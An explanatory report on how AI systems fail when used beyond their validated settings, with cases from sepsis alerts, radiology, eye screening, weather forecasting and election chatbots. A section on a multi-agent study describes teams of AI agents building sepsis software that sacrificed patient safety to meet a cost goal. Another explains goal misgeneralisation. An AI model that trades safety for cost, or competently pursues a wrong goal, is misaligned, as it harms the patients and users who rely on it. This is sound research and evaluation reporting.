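# Modifying Deployed AI Systems for New Uses Beyond Their Validated Settings

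## What counts as a new use of a deployed AI system

An AI system is software built around a model, which is a mathematical function that a developer fits to data instead of writing out as rules. The system is deployed once people rely on it for real work, such as when a hospital uses it to score patients or a shop uses it to answer customers' questions. Before then, somebody has normally tested it on certain inputs and people, for a particular task, under particular working conditions. If the testers found it acceptable, those inputs, people, task and conditions make up its validated setting. Any use outside that setting is a new use, even if nobody has altered the system.

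Developers also state an intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions they say the system is for. This can differ from the validated setting, because a developer can word a purpose more broadly than anyone has tested. A customer who follows the stated intended use exactly may therefore still be putting the system to a new use. A modification is a change to the model, its instructions, its tools, its safeguards or the people overseeing it. Either a new use or a modification can occur without the other.

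### How developers train and test a model

To build a model that warns of a patient's decline, a developer collects past hospital records that show each patient's measurements and what happened over the following hours. The model has numerical settings, called weights, which start at arbitrary values. A training program repeatedly runs the records through the model, compares each prediction with the real outcome and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns in much the same way by predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of text. Its developer then usually trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose.

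An ordinary engineering component has a written functional specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, while a learned component is specified by its training examples. These examples always leave gaps, since no one can collect every combination of inputs. Engineers cover the gaps by assuming smoothness: they assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their answers. It is hard to make some kinds of model satisfy this assumption, and it doesn't help with an input that resembles none of the examples.

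The developer tests the model on data that were not used to train it. Scores on the training data overstate performance, because training fits the model to chance features of those records as well as to the real pattern. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 methods guide, warns that performance is often much lower on separate data, even from the same population. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, distinguish internal validation, which uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses new patients, usually from another time or place.

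A test result depends on the setting in which it was measured. Suppose a hypothetical alert catches 60% of the patients who will deteriorate and raises no alarm for 90% of those who will not. In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it produces 60 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so two in five alarms are correct. In a unit where 10 of 1,000 deteriorate, it produces 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about one in eighteen is correct. The model's weights and the 60% and 90% rates are the same in both units, but a nurse in the second would be right to trust the alert much less.

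In practice, the 60% and the 90% change as well. Van Calster and colleagues give several reasons. When patients are more alike, their estimated risks are closer together and the model distinguishes between them less well. Hospitals measure the same thing with different equipment, or at different points in a patient's care. Even measurements that are better than those in the training data can make predictions worse, because the model was trained on less accurate ones. Using the model can also make its predictions less accurate. If an alert leads to successful treatment, the predicted event doesn't happen, so a model trained on patients without the alert overstates the risk.

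Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single external validation is "only a snapshot" and that no clinical prediction model is ever truly validated. They are right to object to calling a model "validated", a word people also misread as approval for use. It is safer to apply the word to a setting, meaning a place, a time and a group of people for which evidence exists. Similarly, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the findings of a single trial as information about one configuration of people, task, organisation and AI system, and asks researchers to state what further evidence would let them extend the claim. Findings from a trial with one version of a model and users who are comfortable with AI may not apply to another version, or to novices.

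### How to describe a validated setting

A usable description of an AI system's use covers the inputs, the population, the task, the operating conditions, the users and the consequences of error. AgileMD's public registry entry, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, covers much of this for a commercial alert that warns ward staff about patients at risk. The vendor wrote the entry, so it is better evidence of what the product is for than of how well it works.

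| Part of the setting | What the eCARTv5 entry specifies |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Data from the electronic health record, such as vital signs that a nurse has confirmed; raw data from bedside monitors do not count |
| Population | Hospital ward patients aged 18 and over; the entry cautions against use with children, in intensive care or in outpatient settings |
| Task | Estimating the risk of death or transfer to intensive care |
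| Operating conditions | Scores appear inside the hospital's record system and update when staff enter new data |
| Users | Nurses, physicians and other trained professionals |
| Consequences of error | Not spelled out, though staff must not base treatment on the score alone |

The last row has little detail, but a ward needs to know how many false alarms nurses can take before they start ignoring them, and the consequences of missing a patient. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes settling such questions before anyone picks a test. The people affected would agree on what success and harm mean in their setting and record what cannot be observed in any test.

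Engineers of safety-critical machines have long defined an operational domain, the conditions within which a machine may run, such as motorways in daylight and good weather for a driver-assistance system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws on automated driving and lists a mismatch between the claimed scope and the actual domain among the ways an evaluation fails. Its remedy is to define the deployment conditions and the scope of the claim explicitly.

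It is reasonable to count a use as new only when it differs from the tested cases in ways the test did not sample. If any difference counted, every day would bring a new use, since no patient is exactly like an earlier one. If the alert has already been tested on hundreds of adults on a ward, applying it to a 52-year-old there is not a new use, but applying it to a nine-year-old is.

### Changed use, changed system, or both

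A use can be new even when the system has not changed. The Wells score, a simple checklist that predates the current wave of AI, estimates the chance of a blood clot in a deep vein. Its developers built it for outpatients, and others later applied it to people already in hospital without having to change any item. The 2023 reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes this case. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a European policy research centre, gives a less obvious one. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it on applicants for every job the company advertises.

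A system can also change while its use stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 117,709 Norwegian breast-screening examinations. The women, images and task were the same for both versions. This is a modification without a new use, but test results for version 1.7 apply only to that version. Schnurr's retailer would be in a similar position if it retrained its ranking software each year on the latest twelve months of applications.

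Often the intended use and the software change together. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared a revised version of CLEWICU, software that estimates whether a patient's circulation is about to become unstable. The original was for adults in intensive care. Hospitals installing it asked to use it elsewhere, so its maker, CLEW Medical, widened the intended use to all critical-care areas, including the resuscitation part of an emergency department and post-surgical recovery units. CLEW also retrained the models on 50 kinds of input instead of 80. It tested them on 6,534 patient stays from one health system and 5,069 from another, using criteria set beforehand. These required the instability model to detect about 60% of episodes and about 10% of its warnings to be correct.

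That test addressed the smaller set of inputs. For the wider set of hospital areas, CLEW instead argued that the software runs on a networked server that staff can reach from anywhere, that staff in all critical-care areas have similar training and experience, and that installation is the same throughout. This argument may well be sound, but the published summary reports results by health system rather than by type of unit, so it contains no separate evidence for recovery units. A recovery unit is within CLEWICU's intended use, but it is hard to place within the validated setting on this evidence.

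A system can also leave its validated setting without anyone modifying it or choosing a new use for it. In a 2023 study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, researchers ran Mia, a commercial cancer-detection program, on three years of stored images from a Scottish screening service. During that period, four of the five X-ray machines received a software upgrade. Mia did not change, but the share of women it flagged for further tests roughly tripled on images from the upgraded machines. The human readers' performance did not suffer. The researchers traced the increase by reading the technical headers of the image files. The same thing can happen wherever one system's output is another's input, including when both are AI systems.

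### Where a system can be modified, and by whom

Schnurr sorts modifications by the layer of the system at which they occur. With instructions separated from tools and data, there are five:

- Model weights. Someone fine-tunes or retrains the model, makes it forget something, or swaps it for a newer one.
- Instructions. In a language-model product these sit mainly in the system prompt, a standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation.
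- Tools and data sources, for example a search engine, a customer database or software that lets the model carry out actions.
- Safeguards, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, or the threshold above which the system raises an alarm.
- Human oversight: who reviews the outputs, how many of them, and who watches the system after release.

The list is not ordered from large changes to small ones. In another of Schnurr's variants, a personnel department adjusts the scoring weights in its hiring software and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. Nobody changes the code or trains the model, but different people get interviews. Changes to oversight are even easier to overlook. If a hospital tested an alert with a specialist nurse reviewing every warning and later cuts the nurse's post, the alert still produces the same scores, but the arrangement that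 passed the test no longer exists.

The original developer can change any layer of its own product, and may push unrequested updates to customers. A downstream developer, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, typically writes the instructions, connects the tools and sometimes fine-tunes the model. The organisation that uses the product controls the product's settings and its own staff, and decides whom to use the product on. A hospital can see that its patients are unlike those in the test but may hold few of the test records, while the developer has the records but may not know where its product is being used. Schnurr notes that a company selling access to a model over the internet may be unable to monitor every use, and may see little even when it has few customers.

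### Why general-purpose models blur the boundary

All of this is easiest to apply to a system with one job. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts a definition of a general-purpose model as one that learns from broad data so that others can adapt it to many different tasks. Developers release such models without one narrow intended use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that, across their applications, these models share little beyond technical properties such as size and training compute. Those properties do not correspond to any particular use. Schnurr concludes that there is therefore usually no assessed starting point to compare a change with.

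Schnurr's examples show how gradually a system can acquire a new use. One company writes a prompt template that takes a job description and a pile of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. It has knowingly built a recruiting tool without altering the model. Another company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some start asking it to compare candidates, although no one ever decided to adopt a hiring system. Models that plan and use tools by themselves complicate matters further, since they may take on part of a sensitive task while pursuing a user's broader goal.

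An application that somebody has tested for a particular job, such as a customer-service assistant with its own prompt, tools and staff, is a more workable baseline than a general-purpose model because people can recognise a departure from it. Developers test general-purpose models on many tasks, but the results are evidence about those tasks, not about every use of the model.

### A hospital alert and a medical chatbot

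Suppose a hospital wants to run its patient-deterioration alert on the general wards, but the developer built the alert on the records of intensive-care patients. Nearly every part of the setting changes. Intensive care monitors many measurements continuously, while a ward may check a few vital signs by hand at intervals, according to a 2019 review, *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*. In the UK the minimum is one check every 12 hours. A ward nurse also has more patients to watch. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, another review, cites estimates that 5% to 10% of hospital patients have a severe adverse event, such as a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care.

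The two systems also define "deterioration" differently. CLEWICU forecasts circulatory instability that calls for drugs to support the heart or blood pressure. The eCARTv5 score forecasts death or transfer to intensive care, and the transfer outcome cannot apply to patients who are already there. CLEWICU's listed settings do not include general wards, and AgileMD, the vendor of eCARTv5, cautions against using its alert in intensive care. The imagined hospital could use the alert outside its intended setting without changing it, or could first retrain it, reset its threshold or change who responds to it.

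Suppose a pharmacy chain has a customer-service assistant, built on a general-purpose language model, that handles orders, refunds and opening hours. The chain tested whether its answers matched company policy and whether it passed difficult customers to a human. Management then decides to offer medical advice. A new system prompt might be enough to launch the service. The chain could also fine-tune the model on conversations between doctors and patients, connect it to customers' prescription records, loosen a filter that blocked health questions, and have a pharmacist review some of the replies. The inputs become vague accounts of symptoms, sometimes from a worried parent on behalf of a child. A wrong answer may now delay treatment rather than cost a customer a refund.

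Real products are moving in this direction. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). A month later the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The pharmacy's new use can begin without a decision by management, when a customer asking about a late delivery also asks whether two of the medicines in the parcel are safe to take together, and the assistant answers.

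## What happened when AI systems were used in new settings

A system can fail in a new setting in several ways. It may be right less often. It may make confident errors, which are wrong answers given with a high probability or in confident wording, so people may not check them. Or it may remain capable but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Loss of accuracy is the easiest to measure because an evaluator needs only the system's answers and the correct ones. Hospitals have measured it on a large scale.

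### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

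*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Such models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About one alarm in eight was correct. The purpose of the alert is to find patients with sepsis whom doctors have not already given timely antibiotics, and the model identified only 183 of them.

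Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how the model was tested rather than from moving it to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team made the test harder by using a clinical definition and discarding scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement was over the definition. Differences between the patients may also explain some of the drop, but the study does not show how much each factor contributed.

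Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. But the model already misses two thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would make it miss more.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC of this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The highest value matches Epic's best figure, while the lowest is slightly worse than a coin toss.

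Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. The second, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), is a collection of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after it went live. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases.

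| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alarms would have been correct. The new version did better at every site. But every hospital had first fine-tuned it on local records, so these results don't show how it would perform without fine-tuning, or how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than the new definition or the new kind of model.

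Even after local training, the model's results differed a good deal between sites. Michigan needs a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a manager there who copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer. The model did worst at the two specialist referral centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses and developed sepsis later in their stay. It also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. At a threshold of 14, the alert could therefore catch an estimated 42% of all sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

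False alarms also remain a burden. Staff would have to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study's definition uses to identify sepsis. But Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

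### How much accuracy radiology systems lose

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms that read medical images, all tested on both the developers' own data and outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on the outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24% of the 86).

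About half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all. Yu and colleagues looked for features of the studies that went with a larger drop and found none, so a hospital can't tell in advance which half its own purchase belongs to. They also warn that the outside datasets were typically smaller, which makes the measured change for any one algorithm noisy. An algorithm that seems to improve on outside data, they add, may have benefited from leakage, where test cases overlap with the training data.

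A newer review found milder declines, but on much less evidence. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and found only six that qualified. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, based on the four studies that list an AUC for both settings. The review's table also wrongly describes a study of nasopharynx scans as one that detects prostate cancer. Its statement that results were "consistently lower" in outside settings does not fit every figure. In a study of a system that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared rose from 87.2% to 91.2%.

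In one of its six studies, a program for finding neck fractures detected 85% of them on its original data and 86% in a group of older trauma patients. But among patients without a fracture, the share it wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%. A hospital that checked only for missed fractures would have missed this increase in false alarms. The outside test used 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

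Some kinds of AI systems have performed well in new settings. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews algorithms that look for macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The algorithms detected an average of 91% of cases in nine studies with external validation and 90% in five studies without it. The studies tested different algorithms, so this comparison is weaker than testing the same algorithm both ways, but it shows no sign that performance generally collapses outside the laboratory.

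### Screening for eye disease in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, went through several kinds of test in Thailand, starting with accuracy. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. That is a fair way to compare an algorithm with a person, but it doesn't measure how often a busy clinic produces an image that nobody can grade.

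In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places the clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The researchers found that features of the clinics and their surroundings affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Observation and interviews can't measure the lost accuracy, but they can find problems in the operating conditions that don't appear in a set of stored photographs.

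The system later did well under live conditions, so the difficulties of 2020 were evidently not inherent to the technology. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, researchers ran it at several sites of the national programme and had retina specialists read the same patients' images. When the system judged that a patient had the disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. When it judged that a patient did not, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4%. The uncertainty ranges for both measures overlap, so the safe reading is that the system did about as well as the specialists. Google was one of the study's funders. The researchers still advised any large programme in a poorer country to plan for local conditions and workflows.

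### Storms and cyberattacks unlike those in the training data

Weather researchers choose which past storms a model trains on, so they can say exactly how new storms differ from its training data, which a hospital adopting an AI system can rarely do for its patients. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data to study how it handles out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in its training. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) lists their work among evaluations that exposed substantial shortcomings in forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. Another such evaluation, a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), found that physics-based models beat AI models on record-breaking extremes.

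*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports a more favourable result. It tests three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, using a score that compares a forecast's full range of possible outcomes with what happened. The two operational models outperformed the European forecasting centre's physics-based system, and by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This does not conflict with the less favourable findings, because most cyclones resemble earlier ones. A model can forecast the average storm better and still do badly on one stronger than any in its training data.

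Storms can also be unusual in their paths, not just their strength. The developers of Pangu-Weather, an early Chinese AI model, based their claims about extreme weather on two typhoons, Kong-rey and Yutu. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) argues that these were extreme mainly in their intensity, not their paths. On storms from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. To judge a claim that a system "handles extremes", readers need to know in what way the test cases were extreme.

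People who attack computer networks have reason to change their methods once a defence starts to work. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, examined systems that detect network intrusions and classify malicious software. The data for both tasks showed distribution shift, meaning that the data a system now receives differs from the data it was trained and tested on. How easily an analyst could detect the shift depended on the dataset.

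They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to test how quickly old data lose their value. For example, an analyst could train a detector on one year's attacks, measure its accuracy on each later year, and use the rate of decline to estimate how long it will last before it needs complete retraining. Steier and colleagues add that if only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the detector can be.

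### Confident errors, and chatbots on how to vote

A wrong answer does less harm when users are warned that it might be wrong. For systems that give probabilities, this depends on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If a model's risk estimates for 100 patients average 30% and only ten of them develop sepsis, the model is badly calibrated, even if it gave those ten the highest estimates. The 2021 Michigan study found that Epic's first model had poor calibration as well as a poor AUC.

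Chatbots usually answer questions without giving a probability, and elections are hard for them because each one brings dates and rules that a language model's training data may not include. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. Dewey Digital did the research for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked each product those questions word for word for 63 closely contested races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

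In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and required steps, were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays an example from the research in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error voters could not detect from the dates alone.

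The products had a different weakness in Spanish. They refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This is worse service, but a voter who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

The makers disputed parts of this. In McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which connects other companies' software to the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive, it said. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the web interface.

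The objection is reasonable in principle, since a model without its usual system prompt, tools and filters is a different system. Anthropic had run its own test with more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, and two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. If part of the nonprofit's test lacked the search tool, the models could have done much worse there. But Anthropic's figures measure how often the models searched, not how often they were right, and a model can search and still repeat an old deadline from an old page. If the results from the web interface really were comparable, the choice of interface explains little. Comparing error rates for the same questions through both interfaces would show whether the choice mattered.

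### Agents that behave less safely in a team

So far the failures have been failures to get the right answer. A language model also has trained habits of conduct, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests, and developers usually test these with one model and one user. Companies now also deploy models as agents, which plan and use tools by themselves, and combine them in teams. The weights are the same but the operating conditions are not. (Fine-tuning can also weaken such habits, by changing the weights themselves.)

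In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team. One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers gave the agents 400 synthetic patient records and tested the finished software on 100 more, 28 of them for patients with sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

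It was impossible to meet both goals. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients. Even if the software raised no false alarms, 27 treatments and 73 discharges would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost goal. The agents had to choose what to give up, and the question was whether a team would make the same choice as a single agent.

The team's project manager split the job into eight parts, and eight coders took one part each. The coders could not message one another, and all nine agents ran on the same Anthropic model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Each figure is based on roughly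 30 team runs and 30 single-agent runs.

In the second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so stronger models don't always make worse teams. A developer can't predict how a team will do on a new job from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team of its copies did on another job.

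The suggested cause is diffusion of responsibility, which is familiar from studies of human bystanders. Under this explanation, each agent attends to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent in a run had tested the complete sepsis software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

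That analysis may be biased because another model, Sonnet 4.6, recorded the behaviours from the transcripts after it had been given the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but the outcomes could still have affected what it recorded. The interventions are better evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, the team's score rose by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work, even specifically for safety, did not reliably help. The explanation fits less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

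In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap and most of the other models showed smaller ones. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its tasks deliberately involve conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller where safety and cost don't conflict.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Srinivasan's team of agents probably missed more patients to save money because of how the work was organised, rather than because of goal misgeneralisation, which would mean a wrong goal in the model's weights. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a substitute for the intended goal because the two coincided throughout its training, and it keeps pursuing the substitute, with its abilities intact, when they no longer coincide. Srinivasan's agents had both goals, safety and saving money, in their instructions. They put more weight on safety when they worked alone,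 and making one agent responsible for safety brought the team most of the way back to that level.

The standard example comes from early experiments with game-playing agents. Suppose a player must collect a coin that sits at the far right of every training level. An agent that learns to get the coin earns the same reward as one that learns to run to the right, so training doesn't favour the intended behaviour. If the designer then moves the coin, the agent that learned to run to the right still jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies, but it runs past the coin.

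Epic's first sepsis model also did the wrong job, but in its case the developer had chosen the wrong target. The model learned to predict sepsis as hospitals billed for it, at the moment clinicians recognised it, but wards need a warning before then. Anyone who read the definition could have spotted the problem. In goal misgeneralisation, the written target may be good, but the system learns the wrong goal from it, and no document records what it learned.

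An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal that a system has the wrong goal, because the system scores full marks wherever that goal and the intended one call for the same behavior. A tester has to guess what the wrong goal might be and build cases where the two goals call for different behavior. The tester must also confirm that the system is still competent in those cases, since a failure could otherwise just reflect a lack of skill. The two problems need different remedies, because a weak system is often harmless, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal may do more damage as it becomes more capable.

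### Does accuracy in the old setting predict accuracy in the new one?

Test results from the original setting still have some value in a new one. Across many datasets, researchers have found that models that score higher in the original setting also tend to score higher in the new one. On a chart of new accuracy against original accuracy, the models fall close to a rising straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

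Accuracy can fall in a new setting even when the line rises. Two hypothetical models might score 90% and 95% in their original setting but 70% and 78% in the new one. Both have lost a lot of accuracy, but the second is still better. A buyer choosing between products could therefore still use the old results to rank them, but would need some data from the new setting to judge whether the better one is good enough.

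Evaluators can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting without knowing the correct answers there. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes earlier work by Baek and colleagues, who measured how often pairs of models agree, which requires only the models' outputs. When models' accuracy in the new setting has a linear relationship to their accuracy in the original one, their agreement follows a line with the same slope and intercept. Evaluators can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting from accuracy in the original.

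The method fails when models rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not the evidence the task calls for, such as a hospital's marking on a chest X-ray. *Accuracy on the Curve* finds that the line then bends into a moon shape, and that agreement between models is higher than their accuracy. This makes sense, since models that rely on the same cue will agree on the same wrong answers.

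Models that do better on the original kind of data can also do worse on a new kind. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this on satellite photographs and on images of handwritten digits whose colour gives a misleading hint about the answer. When the experiments included a few wrong labels in the training data, models that did better on the original kind of data also did better on the new kind, but with many wrong labels, the best models on the original data did worst on the new data. This reversal appeared when training continued until the models had fitted even the wrong labels, and it went away when training stopped earlier. Mislabelled records, such as Epic's billing codes, are common enough for this to matter in practice.

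In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues also objected that an upward trend in the average can hide subsets of the new data where the trend reverses. For example, a shortcut might still work for 900 of a new hospital's 1,000 patients. Model A relies on the shortcut and Model B does not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the old setting | 95% | 90% |
| New setting, 900 patients for whom the shortcut works | 95% | 90% |
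| New setting, 100 patients for whom it fails | 40% | 80% |
| New setting, all 1,000 patients | 89.5% | 89% |

Model A is more accurate on average than Model B in the old setting and slightly more accurate in the new one, so a buyer would choose A. But for the 100 patients without the shortcut, A is wrong 60 times and B is wrong 20 times. The hospital will see this difference only if it knows which patients to examine separately.

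## Comparing the new use with the old one

To know which patients to examine separately, someone has to list how the new use differs from the old one and work out which earlier results each difference puts in doubt. A difference can weaken the case for using a system without changing its accuracy. For example, an alert moved to a hospital ward with fewer nurses may catch as many deteriorating patients as before. But if nobody is free to respond, an earlier trial in which the alert saved lives is little evidence that it will do so on the new ward.

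### A comparison sheet

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists 14 questions for hospitals to ask about an AI system in use. Three are about technology, such as new scanners or record software, six are about the population and setting, and five are about behaviour, including how doctors code diagnoses and how much they have come to rely on the system. The list is meant to help doctors notice when a working system starts to fail, but it is just as useful before a planned move to a new use.

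In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) say developers of medical prediction tools should state the purpose, the users, the place of use and the action that should follow an output. The sheet below draws on both lists and adds the consequences of error, which Finlayson's questions leave out. It describes the imaginary hospital that moves an intensive-care alert to its general wards.

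| Part of the use | Old use: intensive care | New use: general ward | Earlier evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Severely ill adults, many of whom will deteriorate | Less ill adults, few of whom will | Share of alarms that are correct, and perhaps the share of patients caught |
| Inputs and instruments | Continuous readings from bedside monitors | A few vital signs, which nurses take by hand hours apart | All accuracy figures |
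| Definition of the outcome | Needing drugs to support the heart or blood pressure | Death or transfer to intensive care | All accuracy figures |
| Action taken on the output | A nurse at the bedside adjusts treatment | A nurse calls a response team | Evidence that the alert helps patients |
| Cost of error | A false alarm costs a glance; staff soon notice a missed patient | A false alarm takes a nurse away from others; a missed patient may wait hours | The choice of alarm threshold |
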